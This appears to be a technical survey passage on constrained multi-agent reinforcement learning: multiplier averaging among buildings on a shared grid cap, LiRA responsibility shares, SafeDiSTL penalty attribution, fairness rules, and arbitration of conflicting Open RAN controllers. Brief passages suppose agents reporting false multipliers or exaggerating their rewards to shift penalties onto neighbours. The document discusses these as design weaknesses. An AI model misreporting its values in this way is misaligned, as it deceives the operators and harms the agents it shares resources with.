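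Suppose a step at the base is worth 1, and a step at each post is worth that post's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base every second step, which leaves half its time for the posts, but they together need two-thirds. If one multiplier is greater than both 1 and the other multiplier, the agent stays at that post forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to choose the correct one.

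State augmentation solves this by giving the policy the current multipliers as an input. During training, the agent learns to respond to many sampled values of the multipliers. The multipliers keep changing after training. A post's multiplier rises while the agent neglects that post, until the agent goes there and makes up the shortfall. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind. In their simulation, no run of ten steps met the requirement, but the average over all runs did.

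An ordinary Lagrangian method that keeps learning can also alternate between policies, but it has to relearn its behaviour each time it switches. In the same example, it took about 8,000 runs to change its policy after the multiplier passed the threshold. The multiplier kept rising during those runs, which made the temporary violations larger.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the augmented method satisfies the constraints on average with probability one, and that its reward is close to the best possible when the multiplier's step size is small. The proof assumes the agent has learned the best response to every multiplier it encounters. *Saute RL* (2022) objects that it is unclear whether training produces a policy that satisfies the constraint with probability one.

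To test state augmentation on the buildings, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained agents without it, using 414 fixed pairs of λ and ν. Only seven pairs kept grid use within 27% of peak demand and also stopped the backlog from growing. The experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary Lagrangian method would fail, because such a method adjusts its multipliers during training instead of fixing them in advance.

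Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also trained four established multi-agent methods with one of the seven successful pairs. MAPPO and ISAC stayed near the limit at about the same operating cost as the augmented agents, while MADDPG and MASAC exceeded it. These results are weak evidence against constrained versions of the four methods, because none of the methods could adapt its penalties and the pair came from tests on a different algorithm.

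### Agreeing on a price with neighbours

Each building can learn its responses to λ on its own because its actions do not affect another building's demand, battery or solar supply, and because costs and grid use add up across buildings. Chen, Zhou and Huang find in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the usual multiplier approach can have a duality gap when cooperative agents share constraints. The two agents on the network link had such a gap because their throughput depended on the product of their choices. The buildings' totals contain no such products, so acting separately does not create a gap.

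After training, each building updates its multiplier in two steps every hour. The first compares its own grid use u_i with an equal share of the cap among the N buildings:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + α(u_i − c/N))

The second moves the result part of the way towards the average of its neighbours' multipliers:

λ_i ← λ_i − ε(λ_i − neighbours' average)

A building sends its neighbours only this one number. It does not disclose its demand, battery charge or spending.

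For example, suppose three buildings, A, B and C, stand in a line, and A and C can each communicate only with B. The cap is 30 units, so an equal share is 10. All three multipliers start at 2, and the step sizes are α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5.

| Building | Grid use | λ after the local step | Neighbours' average | λ after averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.20 |
| B | 8 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.95 |
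| C | 6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.70 |

The local step sharply increases A's penalty for using more than an equal share, even though the group is exactly at its cap. Averaging then passes part of that increase on to B and C, which have been using less than their shares.

The example also shows a flaw in the averaging rule. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove in an appendix that repeated averaging converges to a weighted mean, with each building weighted in proportion to its number of neighbours. B has two neighbours, so it counts twice as much as A or C. The weighted mean was 2 before the update and is 1.95 after it, so the price has fallen even though total use was exactly at the cap. If A used 18 units instead of 16, the weighted mean would stay at 2 with total use at 32 units, so the buildings could settle above the cap.

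A central program that used total consumption would avoid this error. So would an averaging rule in which each pair of neighbours adjusted by equal and opposite amounts, because that would preserve the ordinary mean. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues state that the local multipliers reach the same value as a central one, but this is generally true only if every building has the same number of neighbours or the same grid use.

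*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) had already used agreement on multipliers. Its agents keep estimates of the multipliers and bring them into agreement while they are still learning. The buildings finish learning first, so when they communicate, they only have to choose among responses they already know. The 2024 paper tests its method on a constrained version of the Cournot game, an economic model of firms that choose how much to produce.

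### What the bound guarantees

The multipliers never agree perfectly, because every hour the local step pushes them apart again. If the buildings average m times per hour, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues bound the eventual disagreement by

ασ × ρ^m / (1 − ρ^m)

Here σ limits how far a building's grid use can be from the group's mean, and ρ < 1 is the fraction of disagreement that remains after one round of averaging. More rounds, smaller local steps and a better-connected network all reduce the bound.

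Disagreement about the price matters only if it changes how much electricity the buildings use. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues estimated that raising λ by 1 changes a building's average grid use by at most 8.44 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Seven buildings could therefore exceed the cap by up to 8.44 × √7, or about 22.3, times the disagreement, plus a term for imperfect training. This bound assumes that the average multiplier approaches the central optimum, but the unequal weighting can prevent that.

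The guarantee is too loose to be useful with the experiment's settings. Both step sizes were 0.01, and the buildings averaged once per hour. In a network where some pairs of buildings cannot communicate directly, ρ is then at least 0.99, so the bound on disagreement is at least 0.99σ and the possible excess is at least 22σ kWh. The buildings stayed under the cap by 2.25 kWh in the experiment. Keeping the possible excess below that margin would require σ to be about 0.1 kWh, but some of these buildings had twice the demand of others. Averaging ten times per hour could shrink the bound to about a tenth of its size. The evidence that a single round is enough comes from the simulation.

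### The same policies with and without averaging

In the main experiment, the network consisted of two weakly connected groups, and one building in each group had double the demand of the others. The cap was 27% of peak demand. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues ran the trained policies for 3,000 hours, once with the averaging step and once without.

Both versions kept grid use below the cap. With averaging, the multipliers converged and cumulative unmet demand stabilized. Without averaging, unmet demand kept growing, operating costs were higher, and the multipliers of the two high-demand buildings rose to 15, the maximum the program allowed. An operator who monitored only grid use would not have noticed that this version was failing to supply its buildings.

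Simple arithmetic suggests that the large buildings failed because they needed more than an equal share of the cap. In a separate comparison with a central price, seven buildings that met their demand together used an average of 44.89 kWh, about 25.7% of peak demand, against a cap of 47.14 kWh. If two of the seven are large and each needs twice as much grid electricity as an ordinary one, each large building needs two ninths of that total, or about 5.7% of peak demand. Without averaging, the update holds each building to a seventh of the cap, or about 3.9%.

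A large building can meet that target only by leaving about a third of its grid needs unserved. Its λ keeps rising as long as it uses more, although the group as a whole has electricity to spare. The same estimate fits the results at other caps:

| Cap, as a share of peak demand | Part of a large building's needs that an equal share covers (estimate) | Unmet demand with averaging | Unmet demand without averaging |
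| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50% | Grows | Not reported |
| 27% | 68% | Stable | Grows |
| 30% | 75% | Stable | Grows |
| 40% | 100% | Stable | Grows |
| 50% | 125% | Stable | Not reported |

A 20% cap is below what the seven buildings need in total, so no coordination can make it work. At 40%, the estimate puts a large building right at its limit, and a slightly higher need would explain why it still failed. At 30% and 40%, the runs with averaging settled at a negative total, meaning the buildings supplied some demand early. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues count any stable total as a success, positive or negative, because only unlimited growth shows that the buildings are failing to catch up.

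They conclude that averaging is necessary for a feasible solution. The experiment supports this for buildings that start from equal shares, but it does not test the obvious alternative, fixed shares proportional to demand. At a cap of 27%, such shares would give a large building 6% of peak demand, slightly more than its estimated need, without any communication. Averaging would still have an advantage when needs change or nobody knows them in advance.

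None of the agents had a misaligned reward. Both versions used the same policies, the same penalties and the same local constraint on unmet demand. Coordination failed because the large buildings were responding to a price that did not reflect the group's actual use. The failure was visible in the measurement of unmet demand, but its cause was not, because a building whose software placed too little value on its occupants' needs could produce the same growing backlog.

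The buildings' messages would not have revealed the backlog either, since a multiplier does not show how much demand its sender has postponed. *Human-on-the-Loop Distributed Control of Grid-Interactive Buildings for Demand Response Participation* (2026) simulates six buildings that exchange information about comfort instead of prices. The buildings bring their comfort states into agreement while responding to a manager's target of 250 kilowatts for a four-hour event. Under that design, the messages would show if one building's occupants were much less comfortable than their neighbours.

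### A central price and a thousand buildings

To measure how much performance drops without a central controller, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues compared the averaging method with a single multiplier based on the true average grid use at every hour. Both methods used the same trained policies in ten matched runs with seven buildings and the 27% cap.

| | Averaging with neighbours | Central multiplier |
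| --- | --- | --- |
| Average grid use | 44.887 kWh | 44.888 kWh |
| Runs within the cap | 100% | 100% |
| Energy cost | $872,978 | $872,229 |
| Cumulative unmet demand | −158 kWh | −108 kWh |
| Average multiplier | 1.49 | 2.11 |

The cost difference was 0.086%, so local communication was almost as good as perfect information in this test. The multipliers differed much more, although Amaya-Corredor and colleagues say elsewhere that the converged value closely approximates the central optimum. The unequal weighting of neighbours may explain part of the gap.

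They attribute the nearly identical results to policies that respond smoothly to changes in λ. The local constraint offers a simpler explanation for the grid figures. A building that eventually meets all its demand must draw from the grid whatever its battery does not supply. Moving consumption from evening to night can lower its bill but barely changes its average grid use. Both methods met the demand, so their average grid use would have been similar even at rather different prices.

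This was an easy test of the shared cap because the buildings' needs were already about 5% below it, so the cap probably did not limit them once they met their demand. Averaging had to stop the large buildings from responding to a false shortage, but it did not have to allocate limited electricity among the buildings. At 20%, the shortage was real, and no policy could satisfy both constraints.

The method also scales well. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained one policy for ordinary buildings and one for large ones, then used copies of them in systems of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 buildings. Training both policies took 26.7 minutes in total on a 16-core processor. Running time grew linearly with the number of buildings, and the multipliers converged at every size. A centralized critic would need retraining whenever the number of buildings changed, because its input includes all of them. For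 the larger systems, however, they report only running times and multipliers, so the results do not show whether a thousand buildings would match the cost and unmet demand of a central controller.

### Peaks, deadlines and agents that affect one another

A cap on average use, like the limit on average delay described earlier, still allows brief peaks, and a few hours of peak demand can overload a cable. Demand response can also create peaks, because many buildings may postpone consumption until the same cheap hour. *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses this more directly by simulating a single service provider that learns what incentives to offer households under explicit limits on grid capacity. Total load stayed close to the limit without new peaks, and the ratio of peak to average load fell by 22.82% compared with no demand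 response.

The constraint on unmet demand is also an average, with no deadline. A building could postpone 100 kWh of heating during a cold week and supply it the week after, and its total would return to zero. That delay would be unacceptable for a car that needs charging by morning or for people in a cold flat. An operator would need to limit the backlog's size or how long any part of it could wait. The theory also covers only the shared multiplier, and Amaya-Corredor and colleagues leave the convergence of ν to future work.

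Separable dynamics, in which each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, are plausible for buildings that share only a grid connection, but not for serverless functions that share one server's memory. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same researchers, allows constraints that depend on pairs of agents, such as a penalty for collisions. Agents exchange messages about the value of their possible joint actions before they choose. The experiments use up to ten agents, and the theory still assumes separable dynamics.

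All the building results come from simulations, mostly in this one setting. Real neighbours might send their multipliers late, lose connection or report false values. A building that always reported zero would lower its neighbours' multipliers and encourage them to draw more power from the grid, and the averaging rule includes no check for false values.

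## Who gives way when agents share one limit

A central multiplier gives every building on a shared grid connection the same penalty per unit of electricity. The operator could instead penalize some buildings more heavily than others and still keep total use under the cap. Cao and colleagues introduce this choice with two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package and the other on its way to collect one. One robot must wait to avoid a collision, but a rule against collisions does not determine which.

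Suppose that entering without waiting is worth 10 to the loaded robot and 2 to the empty one. They decide independently, entering with probabilities p and q, and the operator allows a collision in at most 1% of encounters. The shared constraint is then pq ≤ 0.01. These three joint choices all reach the limit exactly:

| Loaded robot enters | Empty robot enters | Collisions | Total value, 10p + 2q |
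| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 10.02 |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 2.10 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.20 |

In each case, neither robot can enter more often without breaking the limit, and neither gains by entering less often, so all three choices are stable. Yet the best is worth more than eight times as much as the worst. In Cao and colleagues' illustration of the corridor, equal penalties leave both robots waiting, an outcome like the last row.

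### Generalized and normalized equilibria

Write a_i for agent i's choice and a_−i for the choices of all the others. A joint choice a* that meets the shared constraint is a generalized Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i,

J_i(a_i*, a_−i*) ≥ J_i(a_i, a_−i*)

for every a_i that still meets the constraint while the others keep to a_−i*. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games*, give the same definition in terms of costs. Without a shared constraint, it reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

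The economist Gérard Debreu introduced games of this kind in 1952. His proof that an equilibrium exists assumes that each agent has a permitted choice whatever the others do. In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, Rosen (1965) dropped that assumption for shared constraints. However, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* that Rosen's result requires the set of permitted joint choices to be convex, meaning that any point between two permitted joint choices is also permitted.

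The corridor fails this test because, halfway between the first two rows of the table, each robot enters with probability 50.5% and they collide in about 25.5% of encounters. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium exists even if convexity holds only for each agent's own options with the other agents' choices fixed, given a technical condition on the boundary. They add that just finding a permitted joint choice can be NP-hard in such games.

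Rosen's normalized equilibrium is a way to select one equilibrium from many. At an equilibrium, each agent has its own multiplier, which measures how much that agent would gain if the limit were slightly looser. A normalized equilibrium fixes the ratios between these multipliers.

For example, buildings A and B would each like to use 10 units of electricity, but together they may use only 12. A building that cuts its use by x units loses x²/2 in comfort, so its multiplier is x. (This simplifies a game that Cao and colleagues solve exactly.) Any division of the 12 units that gives neither building more than 10 is a generalized Nash equilibrium. Three of them are:

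| Ratio of multipliers, A to B | A cuts | B cuts | Total use | Welfare with equal weights | Welfare if A counts three times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 | −20 | −24 |
| 1 to 1 | 4 | 4 | 12 | −16 | −32 |
| 3 to 1 | 6 | 2 | 12 | −20 | −56 |

The equal ratio in the middle row gives what Tatarenko and Kamgarpour call a variational equilibrium, the one that an ordinary common penalty selects. It has the highest welfare if the buildings count equally, but the first row is best if A is a hospital whose comfort counts three times as much.

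### Shares of a common penalty

Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), the method of Cao and colleagues, gives each agent i a responsibility share ρ_i. The shares are never negative and sum to 1. With N agents and a common multiplier λ, agent i trains on

r_i − Nλρ_i c

where c is the shared cost. Equal shares of 1/N give the usual penalty λc. In the example with two buildings, λ is 4. A share of 1/4 charges A 2 × 4 × 1/4 = 2 per unit, while B's share of 3/4 makes its charge 6, which leads to the first row of the table. The multiplier still responds only to the total cost.

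Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each set of positive shares selects exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium moves smoothly as the shares change, and every binding constraint stays at its budget. If welfare is not flat at the current shares, some small changes to them raise it and others lower it.

The proof assumes that each agent's return is concave in its own policy parameters, that the shared costs are jointly convex in all agents' parameters, and that the same constraints bind throughout. It also assumes strong monotonicity, which roughly means that an agent's own choices affect its incentives more than the other agents' choices do, so the agents can settle at only one point. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that deep policy networks violate these conditions. The corridor also violates them if the robots choose independently as above, because its collision constraint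 is not convex.

The theorem also does not show how often unequal shares beat equal ones. When its assumptions hold, unequal shares can do better at equilibrium only if the operator weights the agents differently or the agents affect one another's rewards. Otherwise, equal shares give the highest total, for the same reason that a common price gave the three server tenants the best division.

A second small game from Cao and colleagues has such side effects. Two agents share two limited resources. Agent 1's use of the first resource harms agent 2, while agent 2's use of it helps agent 1. These effects are reversed for the second resource. If each agent's share of responsibility is the same for both limits, the highest possible welfare is −1/2. Giving agent 1 three quarters of the responsibility for the first limit and one quarter for the second raises welfare to −3/8 without changing the total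 use of either resource.

### Looking ahead through training

LiRA learns the shares while the agents are still learning their policies. At regular intervals, the training program saves the state of all the agents and starts M trial copies from it. Each copy trains for q more updates with the current shares, and the program measures the total of the original rewards in fresh runs. From these results it estimates how welfare responds to each share, adjusts the shares and discards the copies. The real agents resume from the saved state and train for u updates with the new shares.

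A different share changes what an agent learns from a given batch of experience and how it then acts, and so what experience it collects for the next update. The estimate has to include both effects. The second appears only after the first update, so the copies must run at least two updates ahead.

In the CityLearn experiment, q is 2, M is 8 and u is 10, so for every ten batches that train the real agents, the copies need 16 for training and eight for evaluation. Cao and colleagues use the same learning algorithm and random seeds for every method, but they do not report a comparison in which every method collects the same amount of experience.

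The lookahead objective counts only reward, and the CityLearn copies keep the multiplier fixed, so a change of shares can look beneficial because it lets the agents use more electricity. The multiplier has to correct any excess afterwards.

### Four tasks

Cao and colleagues tested LiRA in four simulations. In CityLearn, three buildings earn reward for thermal comfort under a limit on how far their combined demand exceeds a grid cap. In MABIM, an inventory task, 400 agents each restock one product, with limits on rejected orders between two pairs of warehouses and stores. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples under a shared cost, and in MetaDrive, four cars share a limit on safety events.

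One baseline uses equal shares, and the other learns a separate multiplier for each agent. The table gives average welfare and its standard deviation across training runs:

| Task | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA | Shared cost: equal shares, LiRA, budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CityLearn (thousands) | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 | 28.44, 28.73, 28.76 kWh |
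| Inventory (millions) | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 | 21.51, 21.30, 20.35 million |
| Harvest | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 | 33.24, 36.82, 68 |
| MetaDrive | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 | 1.017, 0.890, 1.00 events per 1,000 steps |

LiRA had the highest average welfare in every task, but most of the evidence is weak. Each method had only three training runs, or six in MetaDrive, and the spread between runs is often larger than the gain. The largest improvement was 29% over equal shares in MetaDrive. The improvement over separate multipliers there was about 5%, although that baseline had 1.337 safety events per thousand steps, well above the limit.

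In the inventory task, all three methods exceeded the budget on the first limit but met the second. LiRA was still about 5% over on the first. Welfare was less than 1% higher with LiRA than with equal shares.

The Harvest result is hard to attribute to responsibility shares. The shared cost was only about half its budget, so the multiplier should fall towards zero and leave no penalty to divide. The multiplier started at 0.3, with a step size of 0.05. If the program compares episode totals with the budget, as the table does, one update at a cost of 33 would subtract about 1.7, enough to take the multiplier to zero.

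In CityLearn, the separate multipliers started equal and responded to the same total cost, so they stayed equal. The two baselines are therefore the same method there, and only one comparison supports the comfort gain.

### Why two buildings cooled less

The grid cost adds up the electricity above the cap over 719 hourly steps, or about a month. Cao and colleagues examined one matched pair of training runs in detail. With equal shares, Building 1 was too cold in 314 of those hours and Building 2 in 232, while Building 3 was too warm in 318. LiRA moved responsibility towards the two cold buildings:

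| Building | Learned share | Change in electricity | Change in comfort reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.395 | −37.6 kWh | +4,430 |
| 2 | 0.387 | −32.7 kWh | +480 |
| 3 | 0.218 | −18.9 kWh | −30 |

Buildings 1 and 2 were using too much cooling, so a stronger penalty on electricity also made them more comfortable. Building 1 gained far more because it had been much colder. Building 2 had fewer cold hours, but becoming too warm at other times offset about two fifths of that gain. Although the buildings saved 89.2 kWh, the district's excess over the cap fell only from 25.42 to 23.78 kWh, because most of the savings came when demand was already below the cap.

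Building 3 doesn't fit this explanation as well. At the same multiplier, its share would have reduced its penalty by about a third, yet it also used less electricity. Either a multiplier more than 50% higher or chance differences between the two training runs would explain this.

The result is not an example of the theorem either. Each building's reward depends on its own comfort, and all three count equally, so equal shares should in theory work best once the agents have learned well. A well-trained agent would not overcool its building, because cooling less would raise its reward even without a penalty. These agents, however, had trained on only 300 batches of 12 hours, about five simulated months. The larger penalties appear to have corrected a mistake that longer training might also have removed.

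Much of the average gain comes from this one pair of runs. The pair is probably one of the three behind the CityLearn averages. If so, it contributed 4.88 thousand of the 7.08 thousand points gained in total, and Building 1 alone contributed 4.43 thousand. By the same arithmetic, the other two LiRA runs had grid excesses of about 25 and 37 kWh, so one would have exceeded the budget by about 30% even though the average was within it. One run with equal shares would also have been well over budget, at about 35 kWh.

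Cao and colleagues also changed the settings one at a time:

| Setting | Welfare (thousands) | Grid excess (budget 28.76 kWh) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main setting: q = 2, M = 8, share step 0.05 | −14.51 | 28.73 |
| q = 3 | −18.13 | 29.34 |
| q = 4 | −19.03 | 31.52 |
| M = 4 | −16.02 | 28.91 |
| M = 12 | −16.68 | 29.12 |
| Share step 0.025 | −20.67 | 32.97 |
| Share step 0.10 | −15.78 | 32.75 |

All six alternatives exceeded the grid budget on average, and three gave lower welfare than equal shares. The comparison used the same three random seeds as the main result, so the reported gain is for the setting that did best of seven on those same runs. With M = 12, welfare fell by almost as much as LiRA had gained over equal shares, which is particularly worrying because averaging over more copies should only make the estimate less noisy.

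### Attributing a violation step by step

A LiRA share stays the same in every state, so a building cannot carry more responsibility in the evening than at noon. *SafeDiSTL* instead divides the penalty again at each step, according to how strongly each agent's action influenced the violation. In its motivating example, three robots push a package around an obstacle. If the package hits the obstacle and all three receive the same penalty, they all change course and can deadlock. It may be enough for one robot to push sideways while the other two keep moving forward.

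The method uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that must hold over time, to express the shared constraint. Each run gets a robustness score, the margin by which it meets the requirement. For "never touch an obstacle", the score is the smallest clearance between the package and an obstacle during the run, which is negative if they overlap.

The team's penalty equals the worst violation in the run. Whenever the violation reaches a new maximum, the program adds the increase to the penalty. If the overlap is 0, 2, 1 and then 5 centimetres, the program adds 0, 2, 0 and 3, for a total of 5. A differentiable simulator then calculates how much a small change in each agent's action would have affected the robustness score, including effects later in the run.

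If these sensitivities are 6, 3 and 1 at the last step, the agents' weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program multiplies each weight by the charge of 3 and by the number of agents, also 3, so the agents train on costs of 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9. These costs still average 3, and the multiplier update uses the original team cost.

*SafeDiSTL* tests how much this attribution matters by also training agents with equal weights. The table compares its rate of safe success (reaching the goal without breaking the shared constraint) with the best of four equal-weight versions:

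| Task | Equal weights | Weights by influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving a package past one obstacle | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| Two obstacles | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| Three obstacles | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| Four agents staying in radio contact while navigating | 12.0% | 43.9% |

These are averages over six training runs, and the first and last differences are large compared with the spread between runs. With three obstacles, the method rarely succeeded and satisfied the constraint in 17.4% of episodes. One equal-weight version satisfied the constraint in 70.8% of episodes, mainly by staying away from the obstacles and almost never reaching the goal.

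Attribution did not clearly help in the traffic task, where six regions send vehicles through a central area with limited capacity. Agents with equal weights completed 78.6% as many trips as unconstrained agents, while agents using attribution by influence completed 71.4% as many. Both methods kept time above the limit to at most 0.5% of the unconstrained level.

An agent can also have a large influence without being at fault. *SafeDiSTL* measures the size of an agent's effect but not its direction, so a robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle can receive a large part of the penalty. Influence also doesn't show which agent would lose least by changing course. If the two robots in the corridor affect the risk of a collision equally, attribution by influence divides the penalty equally, whereas LiRA would try to determine which robot loses less by waiting.

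### Is the lowest total loss a fair division?

The agents in *SafeDiSTL* share one task reward, but LiRA's agents have separate rewards, and Cao and colleagues maximize the unweighted sum of those rewards in all four tasks. In the CityLearn runs they examined, only one building lost comfort, and it lost very little. But the method would have accepted a large loss for Building 3 as long as the other two together gained more.

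Suppose the two robots belong to different companies and meet at the corridor every day. Waiting always costs the loaded robot 10 and the empty one 2. If the loaded robot waits in a fraction f of encounters, its average loss is 10f and the other's is 2(1 − f). Different rules lead to different divisions:

| Rule | Loaded robot waits | Its average loss | Empty robot's average loss | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
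| Lowest total loss | Never | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest loss for whoever loses most (max-min) | 1 time in 6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Highest product of gains over always waiting (Nash welfare) | 1 time in 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The lowest total makes sense if one company owns both robots, or if the robots swap roles often enough for the waiting to even out. It can also work between companies if they can pay each other. If the empty robot always waits and receives 3 each time, its company comes out 1 ahead and the other company loses 3. Both do better than they would by taking turns. Without payment, the empty robot's company does all the waiting because its time is worth less.

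Max-min protects the worst-off agent, but here it raises the total loss by two thirds. Its result also depends on the baseline. If outcomes were measured as gains relative to always waiting, instead of losses relative to never waiting, max-min would have the loaded robot wait five times in six, so that each robot gains 1.67.

Two families of rules, generalized Gini and α-fairness, lie between these positions. A generalized Gini rule gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. In this example, it makes the empty robot wait every time unless that weight is more than five times the other's, in which case it gives the max-min division. α-fairness has a parameter that shifts the rule from the plain sum through Nash welfare towards max-min.

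Nash welfare has a practical advantage when the operator cannot verify the rewards. Suppose the empty robot's software exaggerates its loss from waiting from 2 to 20. Minimizing the total loss would then make the loaded robot wait every time, and the max-min rule would make it wait two times in three. Under the Nash division it would still wait one time in two, because multiplying one agent's gains by a constant doesn't change where the product is highest. LiRA maximizes a sum, so a building whose software exaggerated its comfort reward could shift responsibility to its neighbours while the grid total stayed at the limit.

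Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, in *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (2026), argue that maximizing one total lets early advantages compound until a few agents capture most of the benefit. They also object to measuring fairness with a single inequality index. The Gini coefficient, for example, does not show whether the same agent goes short every day or a different one does each day.

Their alternative is for agents with equal entitlements. It allows each agent's outcome x_i to differ from the average m by a tolerance τm, and counts only the excess:

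e_i = max(0, |x_i − m| − τm)

The inequity measure is ½ Σ |e_i − ē|, where ē is the average excess. A multiplier keeps the expected value of this measure within a budget while the agents maximize their total return. The program also records which agents are outside the band, so it can direct the penalty at them.

The formula is seriously flawed because it compares the sizes of the deviations but ignores their direction. If two agents divide 20 units as 20 and 0, both are 10 away from the average, so their excesses are equal and the measure is zero. It is also zero when four agents receive 20, 20, 0 and 0. Moving 10 units from the second agent to the third gives 20, 10, 10 and 0, which is more equal, but with zero tolerance the measure rises from 0 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues state that a more equal division of the same total never raises the measure.

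In the job-scheduling experiment, four agents share one server, so an equal division at full use would give each about 25% of it. Adding the constraint to COMA, an existing team-training method, raised the worst-off agent's share from zero to 3% and lowered the best-off agent's from 83% to 61%, while server use fell slightly, from 98% to 95%. Adding it to WQMIX, which had left the server mostly idle, raised use from 35% to 78% but made the division less equal. FEN, a method already designed for fairness, achieved the best combination of high use and equal shares. With the constraint, it kept the server 94% busy, but the worst-off agent still received only 5% and the best-off agent 52%.

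## Arbitration between separately built controllers in a mobile network

LiRA and *SafeDiSTL* divide a penalty among agents that one program trains. A mobile operator may have no single training program, because it can buy control applications from several vendors and run them all on one radio network. It can still place an arbiter between the applications and the network to accept, change or reject each action they propose.

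Open RAN is an architecture for radio access networks with published interfaces between the parts, so an operator can combine equipment and software from different vendors. Its controllers host xApps, which read measurements and adjust the radio within 10 milliseconds to a second, and rApps, which work on timescales of a second or more, often by setting policies for the xApps. According to *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025), the specifications require developers to train and validate a learned xApp before publishing it. But an application that passes its tests when run alone can still fail when run alongside another, as the serverless agents did.

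*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) lists the three kinds of conflict in the specifications. Two applications are in direct conflict if they set the same parameter, in indirect conflict if they set different parameters that influence the same area of the network, and in implicit conflict if their decisions clash in some less obvious way. The specifications call for a component that detects and resolves conflicts, but *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they do not prescribe a method.

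### An SLA agent and an efficiency agent

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, created an indirect conflict on working 5G software with a simulated radio link. The cell has 51 resource blocks and two slices. Slice 1 should have a delay of at most 18 milliseconds, and slice 2 a data rate of at least 8 megabits per second. Each slice has a quota, the most blocks it may use at once, and a cap limits the total. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the base station scales them all down in proportion. Two rApps adjust these settings every five seconds:

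| Agent | It observes | Its rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SLA agent | Slice 1's delay and slice 2's data rate | Add 2 blocks to the quota of a slice that misses its target, and lower the quotas towards a preset level when both slices have room to spare |
| Efficiency agent | Blocks in use as a share of the cap | Cut the cap by 2 blocks if use is below 72%, and raise it by 2 if use is above 92% |

Suppose the quotas are 22 and 18, the cap is 48, and the slices use 30 blocks. Use is 62.5% of the cap, so the efficiency agent cuts the cap until it reaches 40, where use is 75%. If slice 1 is now too slow, the SLA agent raises its quota to 24. The quotas then total 42, which exceeds the cap, so the base station scales them down. Slice 1 gets 22.9 blocks instead of 24, and slice 2 gets 17.1 instead of 18, although no agent lowered slice 2's quota.

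Neither agent can observe the other's actions or objective. Each also acts on old information, because about seven seconds pass before a change shows up in the measurements. An agent that acts every five seconds therefore takes a second action before seeing the effect of the first.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that the settings will cycle if the agents' reactions to each other amplify a disturbance. The swing should be at least the step size times the delay, measured in control periods and rounded up, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 blocks here. They assume the amplification and do not measure it. Their proof sketch shows that the settings must eventually repeat and cannot stay at the unstable balance point, but it has a gap because it does not rule out the settings coming to rest somewhere else, such as at one of their limits.

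### Admission to the network

With the arbiter, AURA, an agent no longer changes a setting itself. It submits a proposal that contains its identity, the change it wants to make, a priority class and an expiry time. AURA then applies three checks:

1. After the change, the quotas must fit under the cap, the cap must not exceed 51 blocks, and slice 1's quota must not fall below a floor.
2. At least eight seconds must have passed since the last change to the same setting.
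3. The change must be at least one block.

If proposals conflict, those that restore a promised service level come first, then those that raise throughput, then those that save energy. AURA returns a rejected proposal with the reason, and the agent can try again after taking new measurements.

Under the stability guarantee, the agents make only finitely many accepted changes and end within one block of a point where the quotas fit under the cap, and slice 1's quota stays above its floor throughout. The guarantee requires the eight-second wait to exceed the delay of about seven seconds, and the one-block minimum to be no larger than the agents' steps. The wait lets an agent see the result of its last change to a setting before changing that setting again.

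The proof also assumes that each accepted change improves the most important unmet objective without harming a more important one. AURA cannot check this because its rules cover blocks, not delay or data rate. The wait applies to each setting separately, so the SLA agent can raise a quota before it observes the effect of the latest cut to the cap. Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't ensure that either slice meets its target.

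### Results with and without the arbiter

Each run lasted six minutes and included two surges in slice 1's traffic. The table gives averages over five runs, with the first 40 seconds left out of the first two rows:

| | Fixed settings | SLA agent alone | Both agents | Both agents with AURA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range of slice 1's quota (blocks) | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Range of the cap (blocks) | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
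| Range of the cap from the second surge on | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Time slice 1 missed its delay target | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
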